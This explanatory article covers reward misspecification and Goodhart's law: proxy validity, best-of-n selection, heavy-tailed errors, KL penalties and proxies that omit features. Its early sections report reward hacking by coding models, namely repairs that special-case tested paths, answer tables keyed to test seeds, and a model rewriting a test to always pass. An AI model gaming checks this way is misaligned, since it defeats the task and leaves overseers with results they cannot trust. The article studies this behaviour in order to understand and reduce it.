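# Reward misspecification and the value of better proxy measurement at large scale

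## Goals, proxies and kinds of measurement error

In machine learning, reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward that developers train a system on and what they want the system to do. The reward is a number that a computer can easily produce, such as a test result or a predicted rating, and it serves as a proxy for a goal that is harder to measure. Proxies are also common in the wider economy, where firms pay salespeople by sales figures, schools judge teaching by exam results, and drug companies pick compounds by laboratory assays. Many proxies track their goals well enough until people or programs work hard to raise them. The resulting harm, and the value of a more accurate proxy, depend a good deal on the kind of error the proxy contains.

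### A coding model and its tests

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team trains Alibaba's Qwen language models to repair software. The team starts from a repair that programmers have already made to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. Before using the task, the team confirms that the tests fail on the broken project and pass on the human repair. The model then gets the broken project and a description of the fault, and writes its own repair. It receives a reward only if this repair passes the tests.

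The true objective here is a repair that removes the fault in the way the project's maintainers would want. More generally, it is whatever the designer, employer or customer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is whether the tests pass. The optimiser is the training algorithm, which adjusts the model to pass them more often. The algorithm has access only to the proxy, so every repair that passes counts equally in training.

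Some repairs pass their tests but are still bad. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined repairs that were added to an open coding model's training data because they passed their tests. One contained a special case for the exact data path that the test looked up. Another checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a prewritten table. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

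### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a model using such a number. The model produces one or more outputs for a task, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. A common version scores several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the average. Because the algorithm has no information about why an output scored well, it strengthens whatever features accompanied the high score, including ones the developers never intended to reward.

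For many tasks no program can compute a sensible score, and developers turn to human judgement. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the procedure in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The reward model is a neural network that predicts human judgements. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the network learns to give each answer a score r such that

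P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns comparisons between answers into scores on a single scale. Equal scores predict an even split between two answers, and a lead of two points predicts that about 88% of choices will go to the higher-scoring one. A single scale loses a good deal of information about preferences. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out, preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed, and are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The single score also has to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

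Where an answer is checkable, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, which is an automatic checker, such as a unit test, an answer matcher or an AI judge, that decides whether an output earns reward. A verifier may not measure the goal directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), observes that a mathematics checker that compares final answers gives full reward to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. This is an error if the developer wants valid proofs, but not if they only want correct answers.

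Optimisation pressure is how far a search or training process moves behaviour towards high proxy scores. Researchers usually measure it by the KL divergence, which is how far a trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model from moving too far. They can also apply pressure without training by using best-of-n, which means producing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or roughly log n, which grows very slowly. OpenAI calculated that it would take about 60,000 candidates to reach ten nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), which its reinforcement learning runs of the GPT-3 period could reach.

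### Why anyone uses a proxy

The most obvious reason for using a proxy is cost. A careful person can judge whether an answer is factually accurate, but training needs far more judgements than careful people can supply. Outcomes can also arrive too late to guide anyone. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of schooling, which aims at a pupil's later working life, curiosity and citizenship, so schools rely on grades and completion rates instead. The goal is also disputed in this example, because parents, employers and governments want different things from a school, and there may be no single measure that correlates with all of them.

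Sometimes the goal is not available to observe. The Qwen Team notes that people who ask for software often cannot state everything they expect from it until a counterexample exposes what they left out, and that nobody can list these counterexamples in advance. In the team's assessment, unit tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges cover more but are easier to exploit. The team rates expert reviewers well on both coverage and resistance to exploitation, but there are too few of them.

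Convenience also affects which proxies people choose. According to Manheim, the h-index, a popular score for scientists, owes much of its appeal to being easy to compute from a citation database. Spending more money can improve a proxy that is poor because a better one was tedious or expensive to build, but it helps less when the people concerned have not agreed on what they want.

### Fidelity and validity

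Fidelity is how closely the ranking of options by the proxy matches their ranking by the true objective. A proxy that scores every option ten points too high still has perfect fidelity, because the order is right. Validity (ρ) expresses fidelity as the correlation between proxy and true value, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

The correlation ρ between a score and the true value depends on the set of options being scored. If each score is the true value plus independent noise, and the two have the same spread across the candidates, ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71. On a shortlist whose true values have half that spread, the same noise lowers ρ to about 0.45. In Manheim's example, height predicts basketball skill across the whole population, but among the very tallest people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. A correlation of 0.7 across all candidates may therefore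 be a poor guide to how well the score separates the good ones, and choices among those often matter most.

### Random, systematic and exploitable error

A verifier errs when it accepts a wrong output (a false positive) or rejects a right one (a false negative). The rates of these two errors do not show what the errors depend on. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier noise, draws the distinctions that matter for training.

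Random error is error that the thing being measured cannot influence. For example, a bad network connection might lose one test result in twenty, whatever the code. Random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, purely by chance, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so learning is slower, but training still favours right answers.

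Systematic error depends on some property of the thing being measured. For example, an answer matcher that marks "1/2" wrong because its key reads "0.5" makes the same mistake every time. A model can learn to avoid fractions as a result, which is seldom more than a nuisance.

An exploitable error is a systematic error in the optimiser's favour that the optimiser can learn to trigger. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a small task built to show one. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by writing a solution file, which a test file then checks. The model can edit both files, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to always report success. The proxy reward is based on the test result. The researchers also compute a true reward by checking the answer against the original puzzle, and they keep it hidden from the model during training. Each time the edited test produces a reward,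 training makes the edit more likely.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck, 2026) compared such errors in controlled arithmetic training. Systematic false negatives did about as much harm as random noise, while systematic false positives led to anything from a disappointing plateau to a collapse in performance. Two verifiers with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in value.

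Exploitability also depends on the model. Rajan had an older and a newer model attack the same test suites, and the newer one defeated more than twice as many. A loophole that the current model never finds does no damage to its training run, but a developer who counts errors in that model's outputs won't detect the loophole.

### A faulty checker or a faulty instruction

The errors so far are failures to apply a standard correctly, but the standard may itself be wrong. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants) from the design specification (what the designer builds into the system) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves). One of its examples is a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. The tool was trained on the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it gave high marks to applicants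 who resembled them and low marks to résumés with words such as "women's". It may have measured resemblance to past hires accurately, but that was the wrong standard, because Amazon wanted strong candidates.

In the coding case, the task description separates errors in the checker from errors in the stated goal. If the description asks for a general repair and the tests accept a special case, the error is in the checker, and a better test will fix it. If the description leaves out something the maintainers had settled in a private discussion, a checker that enforces it perfectly can still reward the wrong repair. Tests can also reject repairs that satisfy a sound description. The Qwen Team found some that required a typing error from the original code as the expected output. Rajan found cases in which the model's repair followed the written description more closely than the official fix did,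 so it is unclear whether the description or the official fix is the standard.

Reward misspecification includes both careless checkers and mistaken requirements, which need different remedies. Stricter tests help with a careless checker, but they only enforce a mistaken requirement more reliably. To correct the requirement, somebody has to go back and ask what people wanted.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

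The best-known statement about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the quantity of money to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. In a paper that year (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984, in *Problems of Monetary Management*), the economist Charles Goodhart concluded that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he meant it as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The version most people know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later restatement by the anthropologist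 Marilyn Strathern.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, with more emphasis on the people being measured. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to some of the test items. Under Campbell's law, then, the indicator stops being informative and the activity it measures gets worse.

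Neither law explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for noise. The pupil with the top mark is probably able and probably also had a lucky day.
- Extremal: the relation between proxy and goal held in the range where people observed it, and fails beyond. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.
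- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not pass through the goal. A teacher who raises pupils' grades by hand has taught them nothing.
- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, responds to the measure. In a story that may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The regressional effect arises with any inexact measure, even when everyone is honest. The adversarial effect requires an agent with something to gain, and a model being trained on an exploitable reward behaves much like such an agent.

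### Why validity does not stay put

Manheim and Garrabrant suggest that in the cobra story, the agent finds something that affects the measure but was constant or unobserved when the official first studied it. Nobody was breeding cobras before the bounty, so the number of dead cobras was a fair guide to the number of wild ones killed, and the earlier data could not have revealed the problem.

Training can sharply weaken the correlation between a proxy and the true objective, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts by an untrained model, 400 are correct and pass the test, 590 are wrong and fail, and 10 pass only because the model edited the test. The correlation between passing and being correct is 0.98. Training then rewards the edits as well as the correct solutions, and editing the test is easier than solving the task. Suppose the model ends up editing the test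 in 900 attempts out of 1,000 and solves the remaining 100 at its old rate. The pass rate has risen from 41% to 94%, the share of correct solutions has dropped from 40% to 4%, and the correlation is about 0.05. The correlation fell because the model's outputs changed, while the test's rules stayed the same. Training has reached overoptimisation when the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls.

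Learned reward models have a related problem even without tampering. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare among the reward model's training examples. Superficial marks of quality can dominate the score for these outputs.

A measure can remain useful even when people manipulate it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse a statistician who fits a prediction formula to data that nobody has manipulated and then publishes the formula. Suppose a lender's formula gives weight β to some item in an application, and overstating that item by an amount a costs the applicant ca²/2. The applicant's best choice is a = β/c, which inflates the predicted score by β²/c, so applicants overstate an item more when the formula gives it more weight. If everyone faces the same cost, everyone's score rises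 by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change and the lender can subtract the excess. Where this cost differs between applicants, the scores partly reflect skill at manipulation, and Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which such differences make it impossible to remove the bias entirely.

Any validity figure should therefore come with a description of the set of options it came from and how hard the measure was being optimised against at the time. To measure validity after training, developers have to judge the trained model's outputs against the true objective, which requires some of the slow, expensive judgement that the proxy was meant to avoid.

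## Choosing the best of many by a noisy measure

The value of a better proxy is easiest to calculate when noise in the scores is the only problem. Suppose a buyer scores n answers from a language model, job applicants or compounds in a drug screen, and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n), and that the candidates cannot change to suit the scoring.

### The selection formula

Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each score is the true value plus independent normal error. A candidate who scores z standard deviations above the mean is then, on average, ρσz better than the average candidate, where ρ is the validity, the correlation between score and true value. The factor ρ appears because a high score is partly luck. With a validity of 0.5, a candidate two standard deviations above the mean on the proxy is on average only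 one standard deviation above the mean in true value.

The winner is the candidate with the largest z. If m(n) is the average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

expected gain = ρ × σ × m(n),

where the gain is the winner's true value minus that of a candidate picked at random.

The function m(n) grows slowly because the normal distribution thins out quickly. The chance that a draw exceeds z shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2), and the best of n draws should lie near the level that one draw in n exceeds. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 ln n). This formula describes the growth well but overstates the level. For n = 1,000 it gives 3.72, while the true average is 3.24. A standard correction subtracts (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)), which lowers the figure to 3.12. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*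 (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) also uses this correction.

### A better measure or more candidates

With 1,000 candidates and true value measured in units of σ, a proxy with ρ = 0.5 yields a gain of 1.62, and one with ρ = 0.6 yields 1.94. For the weaker proxy to yield 1.94, m(n) has to rise to 3.89, which takes about 12,000 candidates. It would need about 200,000 to match a proxy with ρ = 0.7 used on 1,000.

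| Candidates | m(n) | Gain at ρ = 0.5 | Gain at ρ = 0.6 | Candidates needed at ρ = 0.5 to match ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 300,000 |

The gain is proportional to the proxy's validity, ρ, so raising validity by a fifth raises the gain by a fifth for any number of candidates, n. The gain grows only with the square root of ln n, or roughly the square root of the KL divergence. Because ρ multiplies m(n), the same improvement in validity adds more to the gain when there are more candidates. An extra 0.1 of validity adds 0.15σ with ten candidates and 0.49σ with a million.

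The last column of the table also gives the limit on how many times more resources a better proxy can use per candidate and still be more efficient than a larger search. With 1,000 candidates, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 takes fewer resources to reach a gain of 1.94 than searching more candidates at 0.5, as long as producing and scoring each candidate takes less than about 12 times the resources. With ten candidates, the limit is about 1.9 times. If the better proxy instead needs a fixed amount of extra resources, as a more thorough set of tests might, a large search also spreads that amount over more candidates.

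### The optimizer's curse

The winner's score is a poor predictor of its true value. At ρ = 0.5, the error has three times the variance of the true value, so the scores have a standard deviation of 2σ. The best of 1,000 scores averages 6.48σ, but the candidate with that score has an average true value of 1.62σ. At ρ = 0.6, the winning score averages 5.40σ and its candidate's true value averages 1.94σ. A buyer who chose between these proxies by their winning scores would therefore keep the worse one.

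*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces the paper's first example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Three alternatives each have a true value of zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who acts on it can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four alternatives and 1.54 with ten.

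The proof requires only that the estimates be unbiased. The winner, the alternative with the highest estimate, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best alternative and a true value no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as the best alternative's error. The best alternative's error averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

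The effect is weaker when the alternatives really differ, though not by as much as Smith and Winkler first reported. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate identifies the best alternative 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally gave the expected disappointment as 0.22, but in 2007 they corrected it to 0.54 because of a simulation error. Errors that all the alternatives share do less harm. If an analyst compares several ways of developing one oil field, a mistake about the amount of oil raises or lowers all the estimates together.

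Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst specifies a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors, then uses Bayes' rule to rank the alternatives by their expected true values given the estimates. In the normal model, this multiplies each score's distance from the average by ρ². The winning score of 6.48 becomes 0.25 × 6.48 = 1.62, which is the candidate's expected true value.

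But every score shrinks by the same proportion, so the order doesn't change and the buyer takes the same candidate. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) likewise says that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast and that the decision may be perfectly good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, treats picking the best option and estimating its value as separate objectives that need different corrections. Firms need the estimate to justify putting a treatment into use.

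The correction can change the choice when some estimates are more precise than others. A comment on lukeprog's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. If a buyer believed beforehand that each box holds about 45 coins, give or take 5, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate for the box labeled 60 to about 49. The estimate for the exactly labeled box stays at 50, so the buyer correctly chooses that one.

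The buyer still needs a basis for that prior belief. Ben-Haim asks where the required distributions would come from, and for a new kind of output there may be no record to estimate them from. When all the scores are equally noisy, a higher ρ increases the true value of what the buyer gets, but even a perfect correction does not.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the normal model, where errors are independent and normally distributed, more selection always helps. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation, however, the true objective typically began to fall at about ten nats of KL divergence, a fall that such errors cannot produce.

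If the correlation between score and true value is ρ = 0.5 overall, it is only about 0.15 within the highest-scoring thousandth. The expected true value still rises with the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign form of Goodhart's law and shows that it also holds when normal errors are correlated with the goal, provided the goal has the larger variance.

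An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Power-law and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, unlike normal and exponential ones. When a normal error and a normal true value add up to a very high score, both are probably high. But when the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary candidate with an enormous error.

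Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. They write the score as V + X, where V is the true value and X the error, and keep only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t. As t rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates tends to the average of all candidates, as if the buyer had picked at random. The conditions are:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
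- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors is, in the limit, exactly twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high level.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero.

A companion theorem covers light-tailed errors. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero, then the expected true value grows without limit as t rises. Normal errors meet the last condition, but exponential errors do not because their ratio is constant.

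El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study that borderline case by adding independent exponential error to a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Beyond a threshold, stricter selection leaves the expected goal unchanged. They call this weak Goodhart, and reserve strong Goodhart for cases in which the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

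With the same goal but a power-law error, whose density falls as x^(−β) with β above 3, they find the strong form. As the selection threshold rises, the expected goal first increases and then drops back to the unselected average. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold. Under a power law, errors that must exceed a larger value tend to exceed it by more, so the highest scores go disproportionately to poor candidates.

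El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the harm can start once the selected fraction falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By this rule, a buyer whose measure has a correlation ρ of 0.99 with the goal should keep at least the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from an approximation that assumes small errors and a goal with an upper limit.

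If the goal and the error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the correlation between goal and measure among the top scores tends to 1, so the measure becomes an excellent guide. If the error does, the correlation turns negative, but perhaps only under very strict selection. In one example, the effect is strong only among the top one in four million.

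El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for log-normal error are harder to accept. They show the expected value of the goal rising, falling and then rising again to a new high, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that the numerical results may be unreliable. The theorem by Kwa and colleagues applies to this case because the goal is bounded and log-normal errors are subexponential, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

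### How many candidates it takes

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to best-of-n with a bounded true value and independent error. As n grows, the true value of the chosen candidate approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, and levels off between the average and the maximum if they are Laplace (exponential on both sides). If the errors are heavy-tailed, it eventually falls back to the average, so there is a best number of candidates, beyond which more search lowers the true value.

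The number of candidates at which the true value starts to fall may be larger than anyone will use. Simulations with up to 512 candidates used errors from Student's t-distribution, which has lighter tails when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is higher. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value began to fall at all six correlations tested. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. A higher correlation delayed and reduced the fall but did not prevent it.

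The selection formula is therefore no guide to the value of a better proxy when the errors have heavy tails. Removing many small errors raises ρ and makes larger searches useful, but removing the rare enormous errors can determine whether a large search is useful at all, even if it barely changes ρ. Two proxies with the same ρ may be equally good for choosing among ten candidates and very unequal for choosing among 100,000.

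### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty is not guaranteed to limit the damage when the reward is heavy-tailed. If the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive ε, some model has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting model below ε. The result does not assume independence. It applies to language models because each step appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

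The new model behaves like the old one except that it produces outputs with rewards above some huge level t slightly more often. Suppose the old model's chance of a reward above t is t^(−3) for t of at least 1. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the old model of 0.15 nats. Making rewards above 100,000 occur once in 10,000 outputs adds the same amount with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If the old model's rewards followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

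If the true value is light-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from the starting model has almost the same average true value, even if its average reward is very high. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

They get the opposite result when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, the true value has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution. As the developer reduces the penalty towards zero, the true value of the optimal model grows without limit. They take for granted that an optimal model exists at every penalty strength, which holds for normal tails but fails for exponential ones once the penalty is weak enough.

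The catastrophic result shows that bad models with low KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe but can itself be misspecified. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so capping a trading program's reward removes its incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

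Best-of-n is safer in this respect because its KL divergence depends only on n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, up to a change of scale. The winner's reward then grows no faster than a power of ln n, so best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem. When θ is below 1, the tails can still be heavy, and the winner may end up no better than a random pick.

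### Errors that depend on the true value

The reassuring results for light tails assume that a candidate's error has nothing to do with its quality. Yano and colleagues drop this assumption for problems where every answer is right or wrong. Let the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w, with both groups normal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then worsens until it almost always picks a wrong answer. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

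n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means for right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, n* drops to about 7.

Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for bounded true values with normal errors. If the noise is greatest at one particular true value, best-of-n tends towards candidates with exactly that value, which may be worse than the average. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

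Kwa and colleagues give an example in which error is unbiased and light-tailed, yet stronger selection does not keep raising true value. True values are standard normal, candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. As the selection threshold rises, nearly all the candidates above it come from the noisy middle group, so their average true value cannot grow without limit. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because candidates in the noisy group with true values near 1 are the most likely to reach a high score, but the average is still bounded.

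El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selecting ever higher scores can drive the expected goal towards minus infinity. In their construction, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, but have heavier tails where the goal is lower. Majka and El-Mhamdi study power-law errors that tend to be large when the goal is small. In their example, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the thickness of the tail alone does not measure the danger.

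### Tails in actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal for Pythia on random strings and for Starling on the Llama texts, but the results for Starling on random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme rewards found none that a model could easily exploit. Using the best one in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

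This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. It is weaker evidence about ordinary overoptimisation, because the tests measured the reward as a whole and could not separate error from true value. Other researchers had already seen true performance decline in small reward models, which independent light-tailed errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

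Gui and colleagues tested for decline directly, using answers of known correctness. On public sets of 32 answers per question, covering five tasks, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and all occurred in code generation. They also generated 256 answers to each of several mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. Accuracy never reliably declined when the reward models received both question and answer. When the reward model Tulu received the answers to the harder set of problems without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256.

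*Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes an easier check that needs no correct answers. It estimates the tail of the proxy scores for each prompt and uses the estimate to set how aggressively to select. However, the scores alone cannot be used to tell whether the top ones come from good answers or large errors.

Choosing the best of 32 or 256 answers also applies little optimisation compared with a training run. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n depends almost entirely on the top 1/n of the scores. A fault confined to the top ten-thousandth therefore has little effect until n approaches 10,000, and a test on a smaller pool cannot rule it out. A developer who wants to select from 10,000 candidates has to generate at least that many to test the proxy, though only the highest-scoring ones need an expensive judgement of their true value.

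## Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can fail even when it contains no noise. Suppose a university department counts its publications perfectly and tries only to raise the count. Staff time is limited, so at some point the extra papers reduce originality and significance, which nobody measures. The selection formula does not cover this failure because it assumes a fixed set of candidates. Here the optimiser changes the candidates by moving resources from features the proxy omits to features it includes.

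### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, build a model of this process. It has five parts:

- A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Each feature has a lower bound.
- True utility rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.
- A cost function also rises with every feature, and only states within a cost limit are possible.
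- The proxy depends on some of the features but not all. It rises with each feature that it includes.
- The optimiser begins at a starting state and moves through possible states towards the highest possible proxy value.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the world starts with both at 3 and the proxy is happiness alone. The optimiser might then take this path:

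| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Beauty starts to fall | 3.80 | 2.60 | 6.40 |
| Back to the starting utility | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Steep losses | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| End | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step. Once the spare resources are gone, each gain in happiness reduces beauty, and the loss per unit of happiness keeps growing. The last 0.05 gain in happiness reduces beauty by 0.70.

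Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation process settles at a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound there. If one were above that bound, the optimiser could reduce that feature slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy, and get a higher score.

The final state gets worse the further the omitted features can fall. In the example, happiness can never exceed 4.32, because 2^x alone would then be more than 20. If beauty could fall to −10, the final utility would be about −5.7, and if it could fall to −100, about −95.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition under which every incomplete proxy has this problem. For every level of utility, the set of states that are within the cost limit and have at least that utility, ignoring the lower bounds on the features, must be compact, meaning that it is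 closed and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Optimising an incomplete proxy then pushes true utility below any given level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, summarised the theorem roughly as follows: an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad.

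### When leaving something out does harm

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, because it can hold when optimisation is harmless and fail when optimisation is harmful. If the world in the example starts with happiness and beauty both at 2, its utility is 4. Compactness still holds, since it does not depend on the starting state. But maximising happiness raises utility to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, which they may not be in a given case.

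Compactness also fails for every utility function that has a minimum. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states in the same order. The optimiser still goes to the same corner, and someone who started at (3, 3) is still worse off there. It would be odd to stop calling this a proxy failure just because utility has a lower limit.

He proposes two other conditions:

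- Minimal Balance: in every possible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lower bound in the starting state, and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state.

Fully optimising the proxy drives all omitted features to their lower bounds. Under Minimal Balance this misses the best state, and under Actual Balance it leaves people worse off than at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting state, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Both conditions depend only on how true utility ranks the states, so they hold in the same cases for the bounded version.

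These conditions are easier to apply to a real case. Members of a department can ask whether they would give up their present research for any number of papers with no significance. But Actual Balance assumes most of the conclusion, so the argument is only as good as the case for believing that Actual Balance holds. Neth also stresses that his results are about the long run. They don't show how soon the harm begins, and a department may stop chasing publications well before then.

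### What a missing feature is worth

Neth's ideal proxy loss is the highest possible true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. In the example, where the proxy omits beauty, the loss is about 2.4. Measuring beauty and optimising the true objective is worthwhile if the effort itself reduces utility by less than that. Whether maximising happiness is better than leaving the world alone depends on the starting state. It lowers true utility by 1.75 from a start at (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 from a start at (2, 2).

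Measuring happiness more precisely would not increase true utility here, because the proxy already measures it exactly. Including beauty helps a good deal, even at the wrong weight. Suppose the proxy is 4x + y, which gives beauty a quarter of its proper weight. The optimiser then stops at x = 4 and y = 2, with a true utility of 6. This recovers 1.75 of the lost 2.4, and correcting the weight adds only another 0.64.

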